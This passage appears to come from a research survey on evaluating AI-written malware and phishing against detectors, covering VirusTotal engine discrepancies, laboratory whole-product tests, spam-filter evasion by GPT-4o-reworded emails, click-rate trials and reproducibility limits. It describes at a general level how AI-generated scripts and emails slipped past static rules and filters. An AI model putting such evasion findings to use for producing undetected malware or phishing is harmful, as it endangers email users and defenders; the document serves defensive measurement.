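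Security researchers nevertheless kept citing low VirusTotal counts when writing about new attacks. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) argues that a low count doesn't mean the malware can run on a protected computer. Virus Bulletin, which tests security products, concedes that vendors also use command-line engines in spam filters and web security products, so a miss on VirusTotal can reflect a real weakness. But those products also consider the reputation of the website or the email's sender. Virus Bulletin says this context blocks the malware in most cases, though it gives no figures. It warns that exaggerated reports of failure create a "false sense of insecurity" and might discourage people from installing protection.

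VirusTotal still objects to people using its service to generate comparative metrics for antivirus products, a policy it announced in 2016, because some of the products' features may not work in its scanning environment. However, according to VirusTotal's current documentation, the special settings that vendors use for the service can include stronger heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files), connections to the vendor's servers and signatures that are still in testing. The missing features would make an engine detect less on VirusTotal than the vendor's product does on a customer's computer, but these settings could make it detect more.

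### Which version detects more

Researchers have measured the difference several times, with conflicting results. *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products* (Algaith, Gashi and colleagues, 2016) compared nine vendors' full products with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. The researchers collected 3,605 malware samples over 31 days in late 2013 using honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attacks. Each day they submitted all the samples collected so far to both versions of each product.

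Seven of the nine vendors detected more malware on VirusTotal than with their full products, but the overall difference was tiny. In nearly 959,000 paired checks, the VirusTotal versions detected the malware 98.7 percent of the time and the full products 98.5 percent. The gap was wider the first time each version checked a sample, when the full products missed malware in about 600 of some 32,400 checks and the VirusTotal versions in about 400. Only one vendor's full product caught everything that its VirusTotal version did. Both versions recognized almost all the samples, so the study provides little evidence of how they would compare on unfamiliar malware.

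Zhu and colleagues found much larger differences. Alongside their year of daily scans, they installed 36 vendors' desktop products on separate virtual machines and had each product scan the ransomware and harmless programs on four days. They disconnected the machines from the internet to see what the products could do by themselves.

| Files | Number | Average disagreement between the two versions |
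|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, first set | 60 | 25.4 percent |
| Ransomware, second set | 60 | 29.2 percent |
| Harmless programs with copy protection | 80 | 23.4 percent |
| Ordinary harmless programs | 156 | 0 percent |

On average, a vendor's desktop product and its VirusTotal engine gave different verdicts on about 15 of the 60 files in the first ransomware set. Three vendors had disagreement rates above 90 percent because their VirusTotal engines flagged most of the samples and their desktop products flagged none. Without those three, the average would be about 19 percent.

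Of the 36 engines, 25 had higher recall on VirusTotal than in the vendor's complete desktop product, although people often assume the complete product catches more. The desktop products raised fewer false alarms, and 26 of them had higher precision. Zhu and colleagues conclude that vendors' VirusTotal engines are more aggressive and their desktop products more conservative.

The two versions of the engines never disagreed about ordinary harmless programs, but they disagreed about harmless programs with the same protection as the ransomware nearly as often as about the ransomware itself. Some of the extra detections on VirusTotal may therefore have been responses to the protection rather than to the malware.

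The desktop products were also at a disadvantage because they had no internet connection, and some may depend on their vendors' servers. When the team reconnected the machines, 13 of the 36 products gave different results, and nine of those 13 had higher recall. The gap between the desktop and VirusTotal versions narrowed, but the desktop versions still had lower recall and higher precision overall.

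*A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* (2022), an IEEE conference paper, reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that engines generally detected less malware on VirusTotal than the equivalent desktop products did, mainly because the VirusTotal versions didn't use cloud-based detection, in which a product consults its vendor's servers. This fits the improvement that Zhu and colleagues saw when they reconnected their machines. But cloud-based detection can't fully explain the conflict, because VirusTotal's versions still detected more in that earlier study after the machines were reconnected. Vendors may also have changed their settings between the two studies.

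An engine can also do badly on VirusTotal because it was built for a different kind of file. *Maat* reports that one vendor's engine missed a group of Android apps on VirusTotal, although the vendor's Android app had good reviews. VirusTotal was using a version built for Windows malware. The vendor's Android app detected 70 percent of a sample of the missed apps.

VirusTotal's verdicts on phishing links seem to lag behind what its vendors can detect. In 2019, Peng and colleagues set up 36 imitation phishing sites, half copying PayPal's login page and half copying a page from the US tax agency. Of VirusTotal's 68 vendors for web addresses, 18 also offered their own scanners. The researchers assigned each of the 18 one site of each kind, and submitted both sites to that vendor's scanner and to VirusTotal.

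Eight of the 18 vendors gave different results on VirusTotal than through their own scanners. In most of these cases, the vendor's own scanner identified the PayPal copy as malicious, but its verdict on VirusTotal was "benign". Three vendors' own scanners also caught the tax-agency copy, but only one of those detections appeared on VirusTotal. Peng and colleagues suggest that some vendors don't allow VirusTotal to trigger their full scanners, so VirusTotal relies on reduced versions.

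With only two sites per vendor, any single disagreement could be due to chance. Even the best vendors flagged only 14 of the 18 PayPal copies, which were identical except for their web addresses. But chance is unlikely to explain why most disagreements went in the same direction.

These studies don't provide a standard correction for a VirusTotal result. If an engine is stricter on VirusTotal than in the vendor's product, a file it misses there will probably get past the product too, and the study may understate how often files evade scanning. If the VirusTotal version lacks cloud-based detection, the product may catch a file that version misses, and the study would then overstate evasion. A single VirusTotal report can contain engines of both kinds.

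### What a scan leaves out

Zhu and colleagues had the desktop products scan the files but did not test whether the products would stop the ransomware once it was running, so their comparison left out behavioral detection.

A file's contents can be a poor guide to what it does. Malware authors often wrap the harmful part in other code, so a scanner may not recognize an old program in a new package. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* explains that a product may still detect the program when it unpacks itself to run. Virus Bulletin grades products on static detection, in which the file isn't run, and the top grade requires a rate of at least 99.5 percent. But it says a product that detects 87.34 percent may protect its users as well as a top-graded one through its other layers.

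In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026), Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork showed that AI-written malware can evade static rules and still be detected when it runs. They used an AI coding tool to produce seven versions of a script that copies the contents of a folder and sends them to a server. Each new version evaded the static rules that detected the earlier ones. But when the team ran the scripts, all seven accessed the folder, packed its contents into a single file and connected to the server. The team wrote two rules for an open-source monitoring program, one for reading the folder and one for the connection, and both produced warnings for every version.

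This shows that scripts can look different and still behave alike, but not how well either kind of detection works in practice. The static rules came from the same AI tool, not a commercial product, and the researchers acknowledge that a person would probably have made them broader. The behavioral rules named the exact folder and server address in the experiment, which a defender wouldn't normally know in advance.

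The team also tested no harmless scripts, so it is unclear how many false alarms more general behavioral rules would cause. Backup software, for example, also reads folders, compresses files and sends them to a server. The monitoring program checked each event separately, so the researchers had to connect the two warnings themselves. Since all seven versions had the same task, their behavior was bound to be somewhat similar.

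### How laboratories test whole products

In 2007, VirusTotal proposed running each sample on a computer with the full product installed. According to Harley and Canto, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) calls this "whole product testing". Since 2016, VirusTotal has required new scanners to have a certification or independent reviews that follow AMTSO's best practices for testers. VirusTotal thus relies on outside tests to judge an engine's quality, even though it could collect that engine's verdicts on a vast number of files.

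AMTSO also lists tests publicly. Its entry *AV-Comparatives* (2026), for example, gives the laboratory, the 20 vendors, the platform and the publication date of one test. Readers can see from such an entry which products took part, but not whether the samples resemble AI-written malware.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much of a product's protection a scan can fail to measure. In March 2026, the laboratory installed 20 consumer products on up-to-date Windows 11 computers and tested each on 10,000 malware samples. Each product first scanned every sample with and without an internet connection. The laboratory then ran any sample that all the scans had missed, with the product connected to its vendor's servers. It counted a miss if the product did not prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time.

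| What the laboratory measured | Average of the 20 products | Lowest product | Samples missed by the average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by scanning, offline | 91.2 percent | 56.1 percent | 880 |
| Detection by scanning, online | 96.8 percent | 88.2 percent | 320 |
| Protection after all stages, including running the file | 99.79 percent | 99.09 percent | 21 |

The average product missed 880 samples in the offline scans, about 40 times as many as actually got through. The product with the lowest scanning scores, 56.1 percent offline and 88.2 percent online, still protected the computer from 99.17 percent of the malware.

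Scanning scores also did not reliably show which product protected better. One product detected 98.3 percent of the samples in the online scan but let 41 compromise the computer, while another detected 96.7 percent and let seven through. The protection rates all lie within one percentage point of each other, but the best products let two samples through and the worst let through 91.

These results can't be applied directly to new AI-written malware. The laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February, so vendors had about a month to learn about even the newest ones. It also used telemetry, the records that security products send back from users' computers, to choose malware that was already common. New AI-written malware would have no such history, so more of it might get through. On the other hand, the laboratory made the test harder by removing some samples that every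 product had detected. The 40-fold difference therefore shows how far the results of a scan and a protection test can diverge, but dividing a VirusTotal evasion rate by 40 wouldn't reliably estimate how often new malware gets past the protection on a real computer.

The 20 products are also not entirely independent, because eight of them use an engine from another vendor. Three products with the same engine had identical scores at every stage, while three others that share a different engine let through either two or five samples. The rest of a product can therefore affect its results even when the engine is the same.

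AV-Comparatives also runs a test that starts with malware at live web addresses, so a product can block the website before the file arrives. The *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) again covered 20 products and checked whether each threat could alter the computer. This is closer to what happens to a user, and it includes defenses that cannot act when a researcher uploads a file to VirusTotal.

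AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* says that online scanners can't replace the laboratory's work, a claim the laboratory has an obvious interest in making. It also warns against relying on online detections, which don't prove that a file is malicious or that it will run on the test computer. Vendors sometimes dispute samples in these tests, and the laboratory then has to investigate each disputed sample.

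Whole-product tests take far more work than uploading files. The March test, with 20 products and 10,000 samples, involved 200,000 combinations. Scanning first saved most of the work of running malware, since the average product's online scan missed only 320 samples. In up to about 6,400 cases, though, the laboratory still had to run the sample and check what had changed on the computer. Researchers would also need access to the products, secure computers to run malware on and, if they wanted to choose samples as AV-Comparatives does, telemetry from users' computers.

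These tests are also slow. AV-Comparatives published the March results in April, about two months after it stopped collecting samples. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) notes that the detailed reports on its web-based test each cover four months. An AI developer could replace a model before a four-month test ended. Testing connected products doesn't keep the samples private either, because a product may send unfamiliar files to its vendor.

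## Testing AI-written email against live spam filters

To test AI-written phishing against a spam filter, researchers usually send the emails to accounts they control and record which ones reach the inbox. The filter's decision depends on who sent a message, how it traveled and who is receiving it, as well as on its text, so the result partly reflects the researcher's own sending setup. Uploading a file to VirusTotal is different because the file has the same contents whoever submits it. An email's reaching the inbox is therefore weak evidence that its wording got it there.

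### What a filter considers besides the text

A sender's record affects whether a spam filter blocks an email, and researchers rarely have the same record as a criminal. A university account may have years of legitimate use, while an account opened for the experiment has no history, so a filter could accept an email from the first and block the same email from the second.

Mail services also check whether a message comes from its stated address. Under a standard called Sender Policy Framework, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) lists the servers allowed to send its mail. If a researcher resends an old phishing email with a bank's address as the sender, it may fail this check regardless of its text. Changing the address avoids the problem, but the researcher is then testing the filter on a different email.

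Links cause a similar problem. According to *Profiler* (2022), a study of phishing detection, Gmail compares the links in an email with addresses Google has already flagged. In an ethical experiment, the link leads to a harmless page that nobody has reported, so the filter may let through a message it would have blocked in a real attack.

The number of emails sent can also affect whether a filter blocks them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, note that filters block mail from overused domains. If a researcher sends several hundred similar messages from one account, the filter may block the later ones because of the earlier ones. A team that sent all its human-written emails first and its AI-written ones second could mistake this effect for a difference in the writing. The recipient's history can also affect the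 results, since some filters learn from what a person has marked as spam, and a new test account has no such history.

Language models can make fewer mistakes in separating phishing from valid email when they have this extra information. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) had two models classify 23,100 emails, first from the subject and body alone and then with the sender, links and attachment names added. One model misclassified 1,190 phishing emails as valid using the text alone and 882 with the added information. The other made far fewer of these errors (33, then 13), but the number of valid emails it misclassified as phishing fell from 398 to 215. Neither model is a live mail filter. A language model had also generated much of the added information, under instructions that required deceptive web addresses for the phishing emails, so the effect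 on real mail could be smaller.

Mail systems can also remove phishing emails after delivering them. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports 90 days of mail records from a large US university. The university's system blocked 752,087 phishing emails on arrival and removed another 40,944 after delivery, about 5 percent of the total. A researcher who checked the inbox once, soon after sending, would have counted those 40,944 as evasions. Some recipients may have opened them before the system removed them.

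### Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint in 2024

The best-known test of this kind, *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reword phishing emails from two public collections, then compared how three filters handled the originals and the reworded versions. The filters were Gmail's, the open-source SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, a commercial product for organizations.

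The team took 1,200 emails from the first collection and 800 from the second, half of them phishing and half legitimate. It sent the messages to several Gmail accounts and recorded whether each one went to the inbox or the spam folder. For Proofpoint, it recorded whether each message reached the recipient or went into quarantine, and for SpamAssassin, whether the filter marked it as spam. GPT-4o produced two sets of rewordings from different instructions, and the table gives results for both.

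| Filter | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after rewording | Phishing missed, originals | Phishing missed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First collection (600 phishing emails)* | | | | |
| Gmail | 96.8 percent | 94.3 and 88.0 percent | 11 | 41 and 117 |
| Proofpoint | 96.2 percent | 92.7 and 88.6 percent | 8 | 46 and 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 95.8 percent | 93.3 and 86.5 percent | 24 | 55 and 135 |
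| *Second collection (400 phishing emails)* | | | | |
| Gmail | 97.9 percent | 92.3 and 92.0 percent | 4 | 49 and 51 |
| Proofpoint | 95.9 percent | 92.6 and 93.0 percent | 1 | 27 and 24 |
| SpamAssassin | 96.8 percent | 91.9 and 89.8 percent | 4 | 43 and 60 |

Accuracy understates the effect of rewording, because only the phishing emails, half of the total, were reworded. Gmail's accuracy on the first collection fell by at most about nine percentage points, but the share of phishing emails it missed rose from 2 percent to almost 20 percent.

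The paper also gives recall, but those figures are unreliable. The team used 600 phishing emails, but in Gmail's first test the counts of phishing caught and phishing missed add up to 584. Swapping the columns for correctly identified phishing and correctly identified legitimate emails brings the total to 600, so the table probably has them reversed. The mix-up would not affect the accuracy figures or the numbers of missed emails.

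The before-and-after design is a strength because GPT-4o changed only the subject and body. The sender and recipient details stayed the same, so a problem with them should have affected both versions. But Afane and colleagues do not report which accounts sent the messages, whether the messages passed authentication, how quickly they were sent, or on what dates. If the originals and the rewordings were sent weeks apart, the filter itself may have changed in between.

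Gmail put 27 of the 600 legitimate emails in the first collection into spam, or 4.5 percent, which suggests that the test conditions were unusual. *Profiler* cites an accuracy of 99.9 percent for Google's blocking of spam and phishing. That is a different measure, but it is hard to reconcile with so many errors on ordinary mail. The legitimate messages came from online discussions and newsletters, some of which a filter might reasonably treat as spam. Alternatively, the way the team sent the messages may have made all of them look suspicious, in which case Gmail would have caught more of the phishing than it would in normal use.

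It is also unclear how much of the decline was due to AI. The original emails came from public collections that filter developers could have studied for years, so almost any rewording would have made them less familiar. The team did not include versions reworded by a person, which would have helped to settle this. The labels are also imperfect, since Toth and colleagues found that one "phishing" email from the first collection was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

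### Sixty-three emails and three providers

Gmail did much worse in a newer test. For *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), Opara, Modesti and Golightly used GPT-4o to write 63 phishing emails and tested them on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. According to a Teesside University summary, Gmail let 86 percent through and Outlook 96 percent, while Yahoo blocked 90 percent.

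Gmail therefore missed at most 20 percent of the AI-reworded phishing in one study and 86 percent of the AI-written phishing in another. Its filter may have changed between the two tests, but it is unlikely to have become that much worse. One team started from old scams, while the other had the model write new ones. The teams may also have differed in any of the ways described above, including the accounts they used and the links they included, so neither percentage is Gmail's general miss rate for AI phishing.

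The researchers also sent legitimate AI-written emails, which help explain the results for Yahoo and Outlook. Yahoo flagged between 58 and 66 percent of these as spam. It blocked phishing more often, at 90 percent, but much of that rate evidently came from features shared by the whole batch, perhaps the sender or the style. Outlook let through all the legitimate emails and nearly all the phishing, so it hardly distinguished between them. Teesside University suggests that filters accept more phishing to avoid blocking real mail, which may be true of Outlook but doesn't fit Yahoo's results.

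Legitimate use of AI may make wording a less reliable sign of phishing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, compared persuasive language, such as appeals to authority, in human-written and AI-written emails. When humans wrote the emails, phishing contained clearly more of this language than harmless messages. The difference largely disappeared in AI-written emails because AI also added persuasive language to the harmless messages, often more than it added to the phishing. As more people write ordinary email with AI, filters will probably have to rely more on the sender and the links, and tests that vary only the text will reveal less about the filters.

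### Filters that stay the same and filters that don't

SpamAssassin has a large advantage over Gmail for research because anyone can keep a copy of it. A researcher who records the version, rules and cut-off, and freezes any data the filter has learned or looks up online, can score the same email years later and expect the same result. Google can change Gmail's filter at any time without notice, and *Profiler* calls the workings of the large providers' filters a "black box". Nobody can now repeat Afane and colleagues' 2024 Gmail test on the filter they used. Their SpamAssassin result would be easier to check if their paper gave the version and cut-off.

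Chen and colleagues chose ten detectors that other researchers could examine or run, including the open-source filters SpamAssassin and Rspamd. They measured performance with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on AI-written emails than on human-written ones, with SpamAssassin's score falling from 0.45 to 0.31. But the two kinds of email came from different datasets, which the researchers acknowledge could explain some of the difference.

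They also ran a more controlled comparison, changing only the language model that generated the phishing. SpamAssassin's score ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 across six models. The filter stayed the same, so an update can't explain that spread, though it could explain a similar spread on Gmail. Evidently, a single detection rate can't describe all AI-written phishing.

However, a fixed filter is less realistic than a live one. The review covers the text of phishing messages but not their delivery, and a mail server that uses SpamAssassin or Rspamd might do better because it can also examine the sender's address and connection. Gmail also protects far more people than a laboratory copy of SpamAssassin. A researcher who wants to know what would reach Gmail users has to test Gmail, and can report only what its filter did on the day of the test.

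### What people did with the emails

A filter can't show whether an email would fool anyone, so other researchers have sent AI-written phishing to people and counted the clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early trial in which 112 recruits received one of four kinds of email. Between 30 and 44 percent clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails people wrote using an expert method and 19 to 28 percent for generic phishing.

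Heiding and colleagues later found no such gap. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. For two of the groups, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write a personal email. In one of these two groups, researchers could correct the email before sending it.

| Email | Clicked | Share |
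|---|---|---|
| Generic spam, reworded | 3 of 26 | 12 percent |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54 percent |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54 percent |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56 percent |

The AI and expert emails both had a 54 percent click rate, but this doesn't establish that AI and experts are equally good. The groups were so small that the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 percent. A formatting error also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. About 72 percent of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with roughly 38 percent of those who received expert emails without the error. The AI emails included personal details, while the experts wrote one message for the whole group. The trial is better evidence that personalized AI emails draw more clicks than generic spam than that they match the best human work.

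The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", and the researchers told them the real purpose only afterward. This deception was hard to avoid, because people who expect phishing look for it. But people who have signed up for marketing emails may be more willing than usual to click on one.

Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that gives the same click rates, 54 percent for AI-enabled phishing operations and 12 percent for traditional campaigns. The match suggests that the report's numbers came from this trial. If so, the "traditional campaigns" were a single reworded spam email that three people clicked.

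Bethany and colleagues ran a far larger experiment, involving 9,129 employees at their university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email on each of three topics. The researchers edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in features such as sender and urgency.

| Topic | Clicked, human-written | Clicked, AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| A request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7 percent | 21.3 percent |
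| Glasses for a coming solar eclipse | 6.7 percent | 10.3 percent |
| A job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.5 percent | 4.8 percent |
| All topics | 10.9 percent | 12.2 percent |

The topic and the apparent sender mattered much more than the author. Only the eclipse email showed a clear advantage for AI, and with one email from each author, that may be due to the particular email more than to the AI's writing ability. The paper marks the overall difference of 1.2 points as statistically significant, but in a standard two-sided test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cut-off.

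Clicks also overstate how many people an attack would harm. Of the 1,052 employees who clicked, 463 entered data on the page that opened. These employees had not consented individually. The university already ran regular phishing exercises, and its ethics board decided the project didn't need its oversight.

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a smaller test, which the news agency designed with Heiding. About 12 of 108 older American volunteers (11 percent) clicked on emails that chatbots had written. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, and none of those five came from ChatGPT or DeepSeek. However, far too few people clicked to rank the chatbots.

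Click rates for AI-written email in these trials range from 11 to 54 percent, and they depend more on the recipients and the circumstances than on the AI. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may well write more convincing emails.

### Passing the filter and fooling the reader

None of these studies measured both a live filter's verdict and people's responses for the same AI-written messages. Afane and colleagues argue that their rewordings would also make recipients more likely to respond, but no recipients saw them. The university's test emails deliberately bypassed its filters because they imitated internal mail. That was sensible for measuring persuasion, but nobody knows how many of the emails a filter would have stopped.

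Heiding and colleagues came closest to such a test. After their trial, in which more than half of the recipients clicked, they asked two language models how suspicious each of the 51 AI-written emails was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51, and GPT-4o flagged 15 percent. The share of emails that evaded detection was therefore zero or 85 percent, depending on the detector, while their effect on people stayed the same. Claude was not simply flagging everything, since it raised no false alarms on a set of only 18 legitimate emails, where GPT-4o raised two. Neither model was working as a live mail filter, so the comparison doesn't show what Gmail would have done.

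The trial's generic spam email shows the opposite case. Its original text sometimes triggered filters, so the researchers toned it down until every email service they tried accepted it. It then persuaded three of 26 people. A filter test would have counted it as an evasion, the same result it would give for an email that persuaded everyone.

Multiplying the results of the two kinds of study is valid only if persuasive emails are as likely to pass the filter as unpersuasive ones. Suppose a filter passes 50 of 100 phishing emails, and 40 of the 100 would get a click if they arrived. Multiplying the rates gives 20 successful emails, but the real number could be anything from 0, if the filter blocks all 40 persuasive emails, to 40, if it blocks none of them.

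Chen and colleagues compared two detectors and found that the phishing emails one of them missed were less likely to ask outright for what attackers want, such as login details. Such emails may get through more often partly because they ask for less, and attackers might also gain less from them.

The missing measurement affects estimates of harm. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. They use the click rates from the trial and treat spam filters as a cost of about one cent per email. If filters blocked 90% of a large campaign, and the blocked emails were as persuasive as the rest, the criminals would get only 10% of the expected clicks. A trial of 101 emails can't show how many would get through in a campaign of thousands.

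## Whether anyone else can repeat the test

A researcher who doubts a published evasion rate often cannot repeat the test on a live detector, because the detector has changed since the first test and its owner decides who may use it and how much. VirusTotal publishes its limits, so readers can work out what a second team could do there.

### What the free quota covers

Free users can make 4 requests a minute and 500 a day, according to VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API*. A request is one call from a script to the service, and the per-minute limit covers requests of any kind, according to VirusTotal's *API Overview*. Rescanning a known file takes at least two requests. The first returns only an identifier for the new analysis, as VirusTotal's *Request a file rescan (re-analyze)* explains, so the script needs another to collect the verdicts.

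Suppose a team wants to scan 1,000 files on three consecutive days, the schedule that Zhu and colleagues advise for spotting one-day glitches.

1,000 files × 2 requests = 2,000 requests a day

500 requests ÷ 2 = 250 files a day

The free quota therefore covers a quarter of the files. The daily limit is the main constraint, since a script making four requests a minute reaches 500 in just over two hours. The quota may cover fewer than 250 files, because a script that requests a report before the scan has finished has to request it again.

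The team could scan four groups of 250 files for three days each, but that would take 12 days, and the engines would change between the first group and the last. Scanning every file once would take four days, but the team could no longer check for glitches. Otherwise, the team could test only 250 files. If about half of them evade detection, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, compared with three for 1,000 files. If two AI models share the quota, with 125 files each, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 12 points between them.

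The quota pushes researchers toward small samples and single scans, although it is hard to tell how often it determined a study's design. Most papers in Zhu and colleagues' survey relied on a single set of results, but some of those researchers may have seen no need for more. On a free account, one scan of *MalGEN*'s 977 programs would take almost four days, and the scans Zhu and colleagues ran in one day would take 58 days.

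Paid access removes most of this problem. In October 2025, VirusTotal's smallest paid plan, for low volumes, started at $5,000 a year, and larger customers could choose their own request rate and daily quota. Paying users can also see when someone first submitted a file, which shows whether vendors had a chance to study it before the test. Teams that supply new files automatically can ask for a higher free quota. A team producing AI-written samples might qualify, though according to the documentation this option is mainly for honeypots and similar systems.

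### What the terms allow

VirusTotal forbids opening several accounts to get around the quota. It also bars free users from using the service in commercial products, or in business processes that contribute no new files. A university study is unlikely to break these rules, but it is less clear how they apply to an AI company that tests its own model before selling it.

VirusTotal's *Getting started* also has a much vaguer rule, which bars free users from any project that may harm the antivirus industry "directly or indirectly". The penalty is a permanent ban. A paper reporting that well-known products missed most AI-written malware could drive customers away from their vendors, even if every number in it was correct. Researchers have published many results of this kind, so VirusTotal evidently tolerates some of them, but a team can't know in advance which ones it will allow. The rule has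 a reasonable purpose, since vendors would be less willing to supply their engines if people used the service to embarrass them.

The contract terms could be a bigger obstacle to outside checks. Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms*, which now cover VirusTotal, forbid customers from sharing results with third parties or publicly attributing them to a particular vendor without that vendor's written permission. When their agreement ends, customers must also delete everything they obtained. A separate clause lets customers benchmark the services, but they may publish the results only if Google consents and receives all the information it needs to replicate the test.

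The terms contain a provision for free VirusTotal users, so they seem to apply to academics too. Read literally, they conflict with publishing each engine's verdicts for other researchers to check. A team could replace the engines' names with codes, but readers could not then tell whether a group of related products had produced most of the misses. It is also unclear whether a study of AI-written malware counts as a benchmark of Google's service. VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021), which is no longer in force, was stricter and prohibited any use of the service for antivirus testing.

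### What outsiders can't see

Even a team with unlimited access doesn't know exactly what it is testing. Stevens (2008) explained that vendors choose which version of their product VirusTotal runs and how to configure it. VirusTotal kept the details private because it had nondisclosure agreements with most of the vendors. That account is old, but VirusTotal still gives only general examples of these settings. If an engine misses a file, an outsider can't tell whether the vendor's technology failed or the vendor had switched part of it off.

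Using a different multi-engine scanner doesn't solve the problem. OPSWAT, which sells one, disables cloud scanning by default in some of its engines. The same engine may therefore give different verdicts on the two services, so a disagreement would not show that the original study was wrong.

A second team also cannot go back to the engines that the first team used, because a new scan always uses the current engine. A report can record an engine's version and last update date, but this record is sometimes missing, as it was for 15 percent of the verdict changes that Zhu and colleagues studied. Vendors are unlikely to become much more open, because attackers could search published detection rules for gaps.

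### Three ways to repeat a study

Researchers may mean any of three things when they talk about repeating a detector study, and each needs different material.

| What the second team does | What it needs | What a matching result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculates the result from saved verdicts | Every engine's verdict on every file, and the scoring rule | The first team did its calculations correctly |
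| Scans the same files again | The files or their identifiers, and access to the scanner | The engines still treat these files in much the same way |
| Makes new samples and scans them | The AI model, and enough detail to produce comparable samples | The conclusion doesn't depend on one set of files or one date |

Recalculating should always give the same answer, so a mismatch means somebody made a mistake or left out a step. It also lets readers apply a different threshold or answer questions the paper did not address. For example, a reader could use *MalGEN*'s verdicts to find out why its median numbers of flags look inconsistent, or use those from He and colleagues' ISSTA study to count the files that all 12 engines missed.

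A new scan of the same files will often produce a different result, because scanning engines change over time and vendors receive the uploaded files. A lower evasion rate a year later therefore doesn't mean the original rate was wrong.

New samples provide the best test of a general claim about an AI model. If another team generates 100 new programs with the same model and 44 go undetected, the claim becomes much more credible. If only ten do, the reason could be better engines, different prompts or a larger share of easily recognized samples. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by then, which would make the comparison impossible.

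### What to save and what to withhold

Saving the verdicts takes little effort. Scanning 1,000 files with 70 engines on three days produces 210,000 verdicts, few enough for a single spreadsheet. To let others recalculate the result and judge how far it applies, a team needs to keep:

- a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that identifies it without revealing them
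- the time of the first upload and of each scan, and whether each report came from a new scan or an old one
- every engine's verdict, with "undetected", "timeout" and "type-unsupported" recorded separately
- every engine's version and update date, or a note that the report did not include them
- the scoring rule, including any threshold and any engines the team left out, together with the code
- the exact version of the AI model, and which samples the team had shown to work

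Some of these items match advice from researchers who measured offensive language with a closed online service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) asks for the date of each query, the threshold and, if available, the service's version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) asks researchers to publish their code, the scoring date and the texts the language models produced.

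Publishing the samples makes less sense for malware, because readers could use it. A team may rightly withhold its samples and the prompts that produced them while publishing everything else. Hartmann and colleagues made a similar choice for a different reason when they released millions of scores with an identifier for each text but not the texts. Identifiers are even more useful on VirusTotal, where a second team can request a new scan of a file already there without having a copy.

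When a team withholds its samples, readers have to trust its word that the malware worked, and without the prompts they would have difficulty producing comparable samples. Some specialists could still check whether the files behave as reported, because VirusTotal's paying customers can download submitted files for study.

### A changing service and a different ranking

The online service in those two papers was Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and researchers commonly treat anything above 0.5 as toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion. AI researchers used Perspective much as others use VirusTotal. They had a language model write text, submitted it, and reported how much of it the service classified as toxic.

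Pozzobon and colleagues tested whether Perspective's scores stayed the same over time. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to language models to complete. Perspective had scored the openings by September 2020, and the team resubmitted them in February 2023. The number of openings scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The team reports a 49 percent reduction, but its counts give 46 percent.

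Many of the changes look like corrections. The start of a sentence describing arthropods as invertebrate animals scored 0.84 in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023. The start of another sentence, about an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. A user who wanted accurate scores would welcome these changes, but the changes also put scores from 2020 and 2023 on different scales.

The team then examined HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models and added new ones over time. HELM scored each model's text when the model was added and kept that score. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, the team rescored the saved text from all the models. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models' ranks changed, because a model's rank also depended on the scores of the models near it. The share of one OpenAI model's text rated toxic fell from 10.7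 to 9.0 percent, which moved the model from 35th place to 23rd even though the text was the same.

The ranking had therefore reflected when each model was scored as well as how the models differed. Rescoring tended to lower the older results, so some models had looked worse partly because HELM tested them earlier. Comparing VirusTotal results from different months can cause the same problem.

Published research had this problem too. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, compared its results with scores for older methods taken from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts together, UDDIA's score for its most toxic outputs fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent, but UDDIA compared less favorably with the other methods than in the original paper. The researchers found no announcement from Perspective that explained such a large change.

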